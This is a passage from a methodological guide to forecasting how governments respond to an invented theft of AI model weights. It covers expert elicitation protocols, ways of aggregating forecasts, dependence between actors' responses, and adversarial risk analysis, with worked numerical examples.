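The databases contain a biased sample of incidents. EuRepoC's researchers explained in Lawfare that they could not record every attack, so they chose those that had led to a policy response or entered political debate, along with some other categories. Attacks that governments ignored are less likely to appear, which raises the measured response rate. Trends are also unreliable. Segal points out in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations* that it is hard to tell whether states are attacking more or whether companies and governments are just identifying more of the attacks.

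Secret responses have the opposite effect. Defense Daily describes a proposed framework for responding to cyberattacks with options running "from a quiet diplomatic rebuke to a military strike". The quiet rebuke would leave no public trace, and neither would a successful covert counterattack. Missing such responses doesn't bias a row whose resolution criterion covers only public steps, but "none" in that row means only "nothing visible", and readers should expect the government to do more than the row shows.

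Governments also choose which attacks to attribute. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) notes that in the EU, attribution is a sovereign act of member states, whose technical and intelligence capabilities differ. Politics also affects when they do so. Rottinger and colleagues recount that Germany waited until 2025 to blame a Russian group for an August 2024 intrusion into its air traffic control, although media reports had pointed to Russia soon after the breach.

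How much this selection matters depends on the trigger. Past accusations are the right comparison if the trigger is a public accusation, because the future case will have been selected in the same way. If the trigger is the theft itself, those cases will overstate the chance of a response, since they leave out thefts that governments chose not to disclose.

### Adjusting for the case

Suppose an analyst finds 40 occasions on which the US government publicly blamed a foreign state for a cyber operation. In 16 of them, the first binding step within 30 days was a measure against foreign entities, so the base rate is 40%. These counts are invented, as is the table row that uses them.

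The analyst then asks what sets the present case apart. The attackers stole strategically valuable technology, which was true of 8 of the 16 cases with such a measure and 6 of the 24 without one. The feature was therefore twice as common where the government acted (50% against 25%), so the odds double:

16:24 × 2 = 32:24, or a probability of 57%.

Counting only the 14 cases with the feature gives the same answer, 8/14 or 57%. Writing the calculation as odds shows how much each piece of evidence changes the estimate. It also makes it easier to spot double counting, which happens when a second feature that usually accompanies the first moves the odds by its full ratio. With only 14 cases, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so fine adjustments are not worth making.

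Some adjustments to the historical rate have to be made without a count of past cases. SWP's *The Attribution Dividend* argues that confrontation with the main threat actors outside cyberspace has largely exhausted sanctions as a tool, which is a reason to go below that rate. A coming summit would be another. The analyst might settle on 50%, the figure in the invented row, and should write down each step so that colleagues can dispute the size of an adjustment. interface's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that the channels governments use, such as criminal law or economic sanctions, vary between countries and over time, so a rate from EU cases may not apply to Washington.

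Options without precedent should still get a probability above zero. If none of the 40 accusations led to the takeover of a company, the observed rate is zero, but a true rate of 7% would produce that result about one time in twenty. Forty cases are too few to distinguish 1% from 5%, so forecasters have to use judgment to choose between them.

### Collecting estimates from a group

More than one person should make the judgment, and each should write down a number before hearing anyone else's. Otherwise the first or most senior speaker can set a figure that the others only adjust. Formal protocols for expert elicitation differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and in who produces the final number.

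#### Delphi

In the Delphi method, experts communicate only through the organizer's rounds of questionnaires. This works well by message across time zones, which helps when the people who know the subject are busy with the crisis.

Its weak point is the stopping rule. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) reports that studies have defined consensus as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. A version from the European Food Safety Authority avoids the problem by fixing the number of rounds in advance and averaging the final estimates. That suits a response table better, because continued disagreement about what a president will do is useful information for the reader.

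#### IDEA

The IDEA protocol is a Delphi variant that lets the experts argue directly. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each participant researches the question, clarifies its meaning, and privately gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates under code names. Participants compare evidence, look for different readings of the question, and consider why the opposite might happen.
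3. **Estimate.** Each participant privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines these with a formula. Nobody has to agree with anybody.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The pooled group estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and the second round improved both. Part of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous wording. Forecasts of government decisions may benefit even more from that step, since two people can easily mean different things by "an order binding US AI companies". The rest of the result is harder to apply to such forecasts, because governments can change their minds.

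#### Cooke's classical model

Unlike Delphi and basic IDEA, Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts. Besides the target questions, they answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe the procedure in *Expert Elicitation*.

For each quantity, the expert gives three values, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Over 20 calibration questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore have about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the four bins.

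The calibration score is a *p*-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Two invented experts show how harsh it is:

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.0009 |

Expert B's ranges were too narrow, and 9 of the 20 true values fell outside them. An information score then rewards narrow ranges, and the weight is proportional to the product:

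weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

Information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three. If B's score were three times A's, B would still get about 0.3% of the weight. In practice, the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its best score on the calibration questions, so B would probably fall below it and get no weight.

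Weighting experts by their performance can leave most of a panel with no weight. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe, nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, and only two received any weight. The performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.928, against 0.044 for an equal-weighted one. That comparison favors performance weighting, because the same 13 questions were used to set the weights and score the result. The evidence for testing experts is stronger. Across 33 studies with about 320 experts, only 87 had calibration scores above 0.05, although all were established in their fields.

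The model has serious problems when used for a response table. Good calibration questions are scarce, and most of those 33 studies used ten. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

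The questions also tend to be related. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined three social-science studies, two of them on political violence, terrorism and conflict, and estimated that their 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A good expert can look badly calibrated after missing a single surprise that affects many answers. Ten questions about American AI policy in 2026 would have this problem, because many answers would depend on the same few officials.

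*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) notes that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of quantities, and that testing people on event probabilities takes far more questions. An analyst could use the classical model to estimate how many days the suspended model will stay offline, but most cells in a response table are event probabilities. Colson and Cooke themselves pass on a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behavior, as it does in nearly every cell.

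Weighting participants' estimates equally after an IDEA discussion is therefore a reasonable default. An organizer who can recruit people with long forecasting records gets some of the benefit of testing them without writing a test.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose three forecasters have finished their second round on the invented row. A and B expect a fairly conventional response. C thinks the government will act against American developers, as it did in June 2026. The table shows their estimates and four ways to combine them.

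| First binding step | A | B | C | Mean | Median | Log-odds mean | Extremized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 10% | 30.0% | 30% | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| Measures against foreign entities | 40% | 55% | 35% | 43.3% | 40% | 43.2% | 40.1% |
| Order binding US AI companies | 4% | 8% | 40% | 17.3% | 8% | 11.8% | 8.0% |
| Takeover or open retaliation | 2% | 2% | 10% | 4.7% | 2% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
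| Other | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4.7% | 5% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 89.7% | 70.9% |

The log-odds mean converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages the results and converts back. On this scale the step from 2% to 4% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%, so low estimates count for more than in a simple average. Extremizing pushes an average toward 0% or 100%, on the theory that people who lean the same way for partly different reasons should be more confident together than alone. The version used here turns an average *x* into 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

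Only the simple mean gives probabilities that still sum to 100%, so the other results have to be rescaled. After rescaling, the probability of an order binding US companies is 17.3% by the mean, 13.2% by the log-odds mean, 11.2% by the extremized mean and 9.4% by the median. The choice of formula alone can nearly double the probability.

Hanea and colleagues compared such rules on three sets of forecasts, two of them from the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament. The rules differed little in accuracy. On the tournament questions, average Brier scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 in one set and from 0.06 to 0.08 in the other. Within those ranges, an extremized mean did best on most measures, and the simple mean was often among the worst.

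That supports extremizing less than it seems to, because the researchers tuned its strength using the known outcomes, which a forecaster cannot do, and it helps only if the group is usually on the right side of 50%. Extremizing also suits yes/no questions better than menus of responses. Many of the most important cells in a response table are for unlikely but serious responses, and extremizing pushes all of these probabilities toward zero. With the stronger setting that Hanea and colleagues used on forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, the 17.3% probability of an order would fall to about 0.3%.

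The median has a related fault, since it ignores how far C's estimate is from the other two. C may be wrong, or may be the only one of the three who has dealt with the officials involved. Hanea and colleagues suggest that someone who keeps an outlying estimate after discussion may have a good reason.

For a row with several mutually exclusive options, the simple mean is the safest choice. It keeps the total at 100%, and if each forecaster's numbers pass the consistency checks between first steps and separate yes/no questions, the averages pass too. The analyst should choose the rule for combining estimates before seeing any of them, and should publish the individual numbers, because a reader who sees only the 17.3% average will not know that two of the three forecasters put the probability of an order below 10%.

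### A worked case: the IAPS workshop

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, used the IDEA protocol to produce what is in effect a detailed table for one actor. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* is about who will build the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms. The organizers called this system AIR-10. In principle, one could test for it by comparing ten weeks of unaided work with one week of work using the system.

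The condition, which serves as the trigger, was that AIR-10 is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035, and the actor was the US government. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped and also acquired the finished model. A law forcing a company to hand over a copy after training would not have been enough.

The organizers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters and five were experts on US AI policy, whose past employers included the Pentagon, the CIA and a national laboratory. In a three-hour online session, the participants received some forecasting training, went over the definitions, and gave private estimates with reasons. They then saw each other's answers under pseudonyms, looked at base rates, discussed their disagreements, and gave final estimates.

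#### Five base rates for one question

The base rates came from 35 past American innovations, which the organizers grouped into five reference classes, or sets of cases that resemble AIR-10 in some respect.

| Reference class | Government-led | Why it might apply to AIR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% | It may be extremely expensive |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is difficult, and the payoff is uncertain |
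| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It has both beneficial and harmful uses |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | It will affect many industries and may be very profitable |
| Historical AI developments | 23% | Private developers have built most AI so far |

Each reference class is defensible, but the base rate ranges from 23% to 78% depending on the class. The participants also had a tool that combined the classes, weighting each by how relevant they thought it was. With equal weights, it gave 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. An analyst who quotes a single base rate for a new kind of event has usually chosen among such classes without saying so.

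#### The estimates

The average final estimate for a government-led project was 34%, which leaves 66% for every other way of building AIR-10. The participants split the 34% among five forms:

| Form of project | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% | The government need not pick a winner | Rival companies may not cooperate well |
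| Single private contractor | 9% | The company gets funding and perhaps legal protection | The government must pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | It could hire staff from companies if private research were banned | Government laboratories are far behind |
| Nationalization partway through | 4% | A sudden disaster could prompt it | The political climate is hostile to it |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | A military adversary might pull ahead | Companies already want to build the system |

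Two participants pointed out that a consortium was more likely partly because it was defined broadly, as any project with two or more laboratories, public or private. Nationalization still received 4%, although one participant noted that none of the past cases involved it.

The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. One group had six people and the other five, so the gap could easily come from who happened to attend. Participants also gave 90% intervals to show how far a perfectly informed forecaster might differ from them, and the average interval ran from 11% to 61%.

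The organizers checked coherence by comparing each person's overall estimate with the sum of their five parts. Seven of the 11 matched exactly, three were off by one percentage point, and one was off by eight. Anyone building a response table can run the same check with little effort, though passing it shows only that people added correctly.

The organizers also asked who would control a government-led project if there were one. The participants gave 46% to the military or an intelligence agency. Several initially missed the condition and answered as if the question were about the overall chance of a military project, so the organizers had to treat their early answers as invalid. Even people with forecasting experience and a facilitator on hand made this mistake, so a conditional table sent by email needs the condition repeated beside every number.

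#### How little the discussion changed

Initial estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones (R² = 0.9). This figure can be misleading, because R² would stay high even if everyone had raised their estimates by the same amount. Eight of the 11 did raise their overall estimate because of the base rates, but the changes were small on average, and the group finished far below the 59% from the equally weighted tool. The average interval widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

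The organizers took this as a sign that the uncertainty is hard to resolve. It might also reflect the format. The participants saw the base rates only after committing to a number, and three hours is little time to change anyone's mind about how Washington works. Someone running a similar exercise could show half the group the base rates first and compare their estimates with those of the other half.

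#### Why the numbers do not transfer to a crisis

The workshop forecast a policy choice that the government could make at any time over about a decade, whereas a response table for a stolen model covers the next 30 days. A consortium, the most likely form in the workshop's forecast, would take far longer than that to set up, and the history of the computer or the atomic bomb is little help in predicting what officials do in the week after an attack.

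The condition was also a technical milestone that might attract little notice, and one participant expected companies to pass it without any government attention. The triggers in a response table are much closer to the events that participants thought would make coercion more likely, such as a sudden disaster or an adversary's military breakthrough. Five of the 11 said that an adversary's advance would raise the chance of legal compulsion. The participants' 3% estimate covers futures both with and without such a shock, so the probability given a shock should be higher, though they were not asked how much higher.

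Differing definitions also limit comparison. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% among 82 forecasters for control of any American AI company or project before 2029. That figure is not directly comparable with the workshop's 4% for nationalization, because the Metaculus question covers every company, whether or not it is the first to reach AIR-10. The workshop's definition also excluded the government acquiring a system after a company had finished it, which three participants thought more likely. Only that kind of takeover is possible in a crisis over a model that already exists, so the 4% cannot simply go into the takeover line of the invented row.

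## Allowing for the ways actors react to one another

Readers will want to combine rows. For example, a company that sells in both the United States and the UK may want to know how likely both governments are to act against the foreign entities behind a theft. It can't calculate this from the two rows alone, because the governments' decisions may not be independent.

### What multiplying gets wrong

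Suppose the US government has a 50% chance of acting against foreign entities, as in the invented row. An ally has a 60% chance of doing the same if the US acts and a 10% chance if it does not. The ally's overall probability of acting is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 35%, and the probability that both act is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. An analyst who multiplied the two overall probabilities would get 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5%.

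| Outcome | Correct | Assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Both act | 30% | 17.5% |
| Only the US acts | 20% | 32.5% |
| Only the ally acts | 5% | 17.5% |
| Neither acts | 45% | 32.5% |

Assuming the two governments act independently understates the probability that both respond and the probability that neither does anything during the month. It overstates the probability that only one responds, which is one half in the right-hand column and one quarter in the correct column.

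A scenario that combines each actor's most likely response can itself be unlikely, especially when the table has many rows. If five actors each have a 60% chance of choosing their most likely response and decide independently, all five will do so only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). If their decisions affect one another, that probability could be anywhere from zero to 60%, and the separate rows can't narrow the range. On average, three of the five will choose their most likely response, however their decisions are linked, but a planner who prepares only for all five doing so may be preparing for an unlikely scenario.

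### Putting the moves in order

An event tree avoids the mistake by taking the actors one at a time. The analyst estimates the US government's probabilities, then the ally's for each possible US action, then the next actor's for each combination of US and allied actions, and multiplies along the branches. The order does not have to be chronological, which helps when several actors move on the same day. Any order gives the right joint probabilities if the estimates are consistent, so the analyst can choose the order that makes the estimates easiest. For example, most people would rather judge whether London will follow Washington than estimate the probability that Washington has acted given that London has (86%, on the figures above).

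A full tree is far too much work. A row with five options needs only four probabilities, because the fifth is whatever remains of the 100%. But a tree for five actors needs one such row at each of its 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 branching points, so forecasters would have to supply 3,124 probabilities to cover 3,125 combinations of responses.

Few decisions change everybody else's, though. An analyst can find the ones that do by asking forecasters how much they would change the other actors' probabilities if they learned what one actor had done. If only the US executive's first step changes the others much, the analyst can make the other four rows conditional on that step and ignore the remaining links. That takes 84 numbers, or 36 if all that matters is whether the US acts against foreign entities. This approach assumes that the other four actors don't react to one another once the US executive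 has acted, which is doubtful for the UK and the EU.

### Splitting by hidden cause

Governments may also respond alike without watching each other, because they are reacting to the same facts. A hidden cause is an explanation of the trigger that is not yet known to be true but affects how actors will behave. In the invented theft it could be the thief's purpose. Suppose the accused state is equally likely to have wanted the model for its military or for its companies, and that the governments' probabilities are these:

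| Purpose of the theft | US acts | Ally acts if the US does | Ally acts if the US does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Commercial | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Averaged over the two purposes, these figures reproduce the 50%, 60% and 10% used earlier. Now suppose the analyst gives each government one row per purpose and does not link the rows. The ally's chance of acting is 62% for a military theft and 8% for a commercial one. Multiplying within each purpose and then averaging gives

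0.5 × (0.80 × 0.62) + 0.5 × (0.20 × 0.08) = 25.6%.

That is much closer to the correct 30% than the 17.5% from multiplying the overall figures. The remaining gap comes from the ally's reaction to Washington itself, which a split by cause leaves out.

One forecast of the June 2026 Fable shutdown considers four possible causes. With that many causes, five actors with five options each need 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 free numbers, plus three for the probabilities of the causes. This is far fewer numbers than the full joint table needs, since that table has 3,125 combinations under each cause. But splitting by cause helps only if some actors know the cause or have evidence about it. If nobody has any idea why the model was stolen, the thief's purpose cannot explain why two governments respond the same way.

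### Cross-impact analysis

In cross-impact analysis, forecasters estimate the links one pair at a time. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) traces the approach to a game that Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised for Kaiser Aluminum in the 1960s. Each card described a future event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how much the event raised or lowered the probabilities of other events.

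Later, a computer program replaced the dice. The analyst estimates each event's probability, and then how that probability would change if each of the other events happened, taken one at a time. The program picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it occurs, and adjusts the odds of the rest. In the invented case, news that the US had acted would move the ally's odds from 35:65 to 60:40, multiplying them by about 2.8. After the program has gone through every event, it starts again, and over thousands of runs it counts how often each event or combination of events occurs.

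The method also exposes contradictions. If the ally's overall probability of acting is 35% and the US government's is 50%, the ally's probability of acting given American action cannot exceed 0.35/0.50 = 70%. A forecaster who puts it at 80% has to revise at least one of the three estimates. Gordon considers what people learn from such corrections one of the method's main benefits.

The amount of work is a serious drawback. Ten events require 90 conditional judgments and 40 events require 1,560, and Gordon warns that people asked for that many are likely to lose concentration before they finish. He also says it is unproven that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than overall ones. Judging events in pairs can miss responses that depend on a combination of events. For example, the UK might impose sanctions only if both the US and the EU had done so. A forecaster could not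 infer that rule from the probability of UK sanctions given US sanctions and the probability given EU sanctions.

Newer versions reduce some of the work. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) uses experts' estimates of how many times more likely one outcome becomes when another is known to occur. For the ally, this multiplier is 0.60/0.35, or about 1.7. Experts can skip pairs with no direct connection, and an algorithm finds scenario probabilities that fit the remaining estimates as closely as possible, even if the estimates conflict. In a study of 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces, 11 uncertain factors with three outcomes each produced 177,147 scenarios, and a laptop computed their probabilities in 3.9 seconds. But many sets of scenario probabilities can fit the same multipliers. Roponen and Salo start their algorithm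 from a point that keeps the result close to an even spread where the experts gave no estimates, so some of the precision in the result comes from the algorithm.

For five actors with five options, the choices compare as follows.

| Approach | Numbers needed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rows | 20 | Every link |
| Other rows conditional on the US first step | 84 | Links among the other four actors |
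| Rows split by four hidden causes | 83 | Reactions of one actor to another |
| Cross-impact multipliers | 20, plus up to 250 multipliers | Effects of three or more decisions together |
| Full event tree | 3,124 | Nothing |

For a 30-day table, a panel can usually manage only one of the approaches that need about 80 numbers. Splitting by cause is better while nobody understands the trigger, and conditioning on Washington's first step is better once the facts are fairly clear.

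### Whether an opponent's choice is a chance event

Some risk analysts have a more basic objection to the accused state's row. They think experts should not simply assign a probability to a hostile government's response, as they might to a pump failure. The pump is unaffected by the engineers' estimates, but the government studies its opponent and picks the response that suits it best.

In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment that ranked 28 disease agents by risk. Experts gave probabilities for each step of an attack, such as the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen, and an event tree combined them. DHS asked for an outside review, and the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and problems with the way the assessment modeled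 terrorists. A chapter titled *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* objects that the event tree treated deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. Fixed probabilities also don't account for the way terrorists adapt, such as by switching to another pathogen if the government stockpiles a vaccine against the first.

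The committee wanted models that work out the terrorists' best action. One such model was a decision tree in which the terrorist always takes the most damaging branch. In another, the government invests in defenses, the terrorist observes them and attacks, and the government then limits the damage. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by committee members, added that an event tree would have made the September 11 attacks look insignificant, because it would have multiplied several small probabilities. This argument is weaker than the one about adaptation, because multiplying small probabilities gives a correct result if the probabilities are correct.

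In its reply to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that its experts had discussed terrorists' aims and how they make decisions before giving any numbers, so the probabilities already reflected an intelligent adversary. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS also thought that the alternatives made the attacker too intelligent. They assumed that the attacker knew exactly which choices would kill the most people, which even the US government's own models could not always predict. The damage terrorists expect to do is what matters, and DHS said the data for modeling that did not exist.

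Some of the disagreement was about terminology. *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, a commentary defending the department's general approach, counts decision trees as a form of probabilistic risk analysis. The committee itself recommended exploring models of intelligent adversaries "in addition to using event trees", but it also advised against basing decisions on the 2006 assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's deficiencies.

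A response table has the same limitation as the DHS assessment. An expert who gives mineral export controls a 15% chance may have thought hard about what Beijing wants, but the table shows neither that reasoning nor how the 15% should change if Washington changes its policy.

#### Modeling what the opponent wants

Adversarial risk analysis keeps the probabilities but derives them from a model of the opponent. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. The analyst lists what the opponent might want and believe, assigns a probability to each possibility, and finds the opponent's best action in each case. The probability of an action is the combined probability of the cases in which it is the best one. Standard game theory, by contrast, usually assumes that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic for governments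 that hide them.

Suppose the US has imposed sanctions and the accused state is deciding whether to restrict mineral exports. The analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that its leaders care mostly about trade and a 40% chance that they care mostly about prestige. Trade-minded leaders value the restrictions at +4 if the US then backs down and −6 if it escalates. For prestige-minded leaders the values are +6 and −2, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The analyst does not know how likely the leaders think it is that the US will back down, and treats 20%, 40% and 70% as equally plausible. The expected value of the restrictions is then:

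| Leaders | They expect the US to back down: 20% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-minded | −4.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Prestige-minded | −0.4 | +1.2 | +3.6 |

The leaders restrict exports wherever the value is positive, so the probability is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 47%. A real analysis would draw thousands of values from continuous ranges, but the steps are the same.

In the model, the 47% estimate depends on how likely the leaders think Washington is to back down. If Washington convinced them that the chance was at most 20%, no version of them would restrict exports. The drop from 47% to zero is too sharp to take literally, because the example has only six cases, but reporting 47% alone would have hidden the importance of American resolve.

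This method addresses the department's complaint about all-knowing terrorists, since the opponent acts on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. It does not supply the missing data, though. The +4 and −6 are guesses, and estimating what the leaders expect from Washington requires more guesses about how they think Washington sees them. Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two such levels deep except in highly structured games like chess, so the analyst can stop early, but they warn that every version of the method takes significant effort. *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026), which uses the method to route a convoy through a city during an insurgency, found that it gave the traveler an advantage, but the opponent was also part of the model. For a response table, the method is probably worth the effort for one or two cells on which a major decision depends.

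An opponent may also learn something before acting. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which everyone agrees that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. An attacker who can learn nothing more chooses B, but one who can find out in advance whether B will work chooses B 60% of the time and A the other 40%. Against the second attacker, protecting only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defenses between A and B saves 576,000. An accused state might similarly find out privately whether Washington's allies will support sanctions, and choose its response accordingly. Forecasters should therefore ask what each actor is likely to know by the time it decides.

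### A chain of claims about a rival

The same difficulty arises in a dispute about superintelligence, an AI system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build one. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks their argument into three claims about China and a US project and gives each a probability.

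| Claim | Probability | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone builds superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | Nuclear deterrence might survive even superintelligence |
| If so, China's sabotage delays US development by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust American promises to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, or might expect to catch up by stealing weights |
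| If both hold, the US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The American public would rather avoid nuclear war than achieve dominance | The US might think China was bluffing, or move AI development into hardened data centers |

Delaney treats the claims as "largely independent" and multiplies their probabilities to get about 25%. The multiplication is valid even if the claims are not independent, because each probability is conditional on the claims before it, as in an event tree.

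The later claim affects the earlier one because, as Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects the US to escalate. The 60% for sabotage therefore already includes a guess about American resolve, and an analyst who revises one of the two numbers has to reconsider the other. If the US publicly committed to retaliation, the chance that it would back down might fall from 60% to 40%. Changing that number alone lowers the total to 17%. If China's chance of successful sabotage also fell to 40%, the total would be 11%.

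The chain also leaves out deterrence that works without an attack. Delaney notes that a US government that expected sabotage, and expected to give in to it, might decide not to race for superintelligence. The claim about sabotage would then be false even though the threat had succeeded, so the 25% covers only one route to American restraint.

War would also change the numbers. Delaney thinks attacks on US soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. An American retreat might also be less likely during a war. If so, each 60% is an average over two very different situations, and a forecaster could estimate the chain separately with and without a war, as with a hidden cause.

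### Seeing a decision and making one

In the invented case, the ally has a 60% chance of acting if the US does. A company that learns that Washington has imposed sanctions can use that figure, but an American official deciding whether to impose them can't.

To the company, the sanctions are evidence. Washington acts against 80% of military thefts and 20% of commercial ones, so the news raises the probability of a military purpose from 50% to 80%, and the ally is readier to act against a military theft anyway. The official learns nothing about the thief from his or her own decision. If the official has no other information about the purpose, both purposes remain equally likely, and the ally's probabilities are

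- if we act: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%;
- if we do not: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%.

Imposing sanctions therefore raises the chance of allied support by 27.5 percentage points. An official who took the 60% and 10% straight from the ally's row would expect a gain of 50 points, and might sanction a foreign state hoping for a coalition that was much less likely to form than they thought.

The blogger Dynomight has raised this point against conditional prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition is not met. *Prediction market does not imply causation* argues that such markets share the problems of observational studies. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* adds that even a perfectly accurate conditional probability describes what to expect if we observe the condition, which may differ from what would happen if we brought it about. This distinction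 is critical to futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* constructs an example, involving a US presidential election and Kim Jong-Un, in which a society makes the wrong decision by following the market.

Hanson's reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, points out that conditioning prices on random decisions solves the problem. If a coin toss determined whether the US imposed sanctions, the sanctions would reveal nothing about the theft, and the ally's response would measure their effect. That could work for minor decisions that a government makes often. But no president is likely to sanction a foreign power on a coin toss, and traders betting on a one-off crisis would have little chance to learn from such tosses.

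The problem is easier to fix in a response table, because the analyst usually knows who will use it. Forecasters can assume that the user has particular information, then estimate the responses to each option the user might choose, holding the facts of the theft fixed. An official with good intelligence that the theft was commercial would see a 20% chance of allied support after sanctions and 5% without them. Labeling rows "if we see" or "if we do" would prevent some of the confusion, but forecasters have to know which question they are answering before they give a number.

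### When the actors read the table

Publishing a table can change the decisions it forecasts. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who reads the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. That leaves the middle one as the most likely attack, so the ranking is self-defeating. Another attacker, who has no idea what will work, copies whichever attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. In that case the ranking is self-fulfilling, and a list in random order would have been just as accurate.

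The actors in a response table have reasons to read it, and what they read may change what they do. A published 60% chance that the UK will join American sanctions could encourage Washington to impose them, which would make British sanctions more likely. A published 10% chance could prompt American diplomats to lobby London, and if they succeed, the forecast will look wrong because they acted on it.

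In principle, forecasters can allow for this by finding a probability that stays correct after people read it. Suppose the accused state offers concessions more readily when it expects sanctions, so that publishing a probability *p* of sanctions makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Publishing 80% would reduce the true figure to 32%, but publishing 50% would leave it at 50%. In practice, nobody knows the formula, and several actors may react to the same table in different ways.

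Keeping a table secret prevents these effects, but it also prevents useful ones. Brown and Cox note that a defender can sometimes reduce a threat by revealing credible information about its countermeasures, and a government might publish a high probability of sanctions for the same reason. Because such a number is partly a threat, other forecasters should be wary of treating it as an honest estimate. An analyst who wants to score a table later should at least record who received it and when, and keep a copy of the estimates made before any actor in the table could have seen them.

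## Rating confidence and avoiding false precision

A probability does not show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose an analyst makes two forecasts, both of 50%. The first is that a government will expel diplomats within a month of a spying accusation. It rests on 40 comparable accusations, 20 of which led to expulsions. The second is that an AI company will suspend a model within a week of losing its weights. The analyst knows of no company that has been in that position, and 50% is just an even split between yes and no. (Both cases are invented.)

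The difference matters as soon as there is something new to learn. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a rate from past cases, is

(times it happened + 1) / (cases + 2).

Past cases give a probability of 50% for both the expulsion (21 of 42) and the suspension (1 of 2). If one more case were added to each set and the event happened both times, the expulsion forecast would rise to 51% (22 of 43) and the suspension forecast to 67% (2 of 3).

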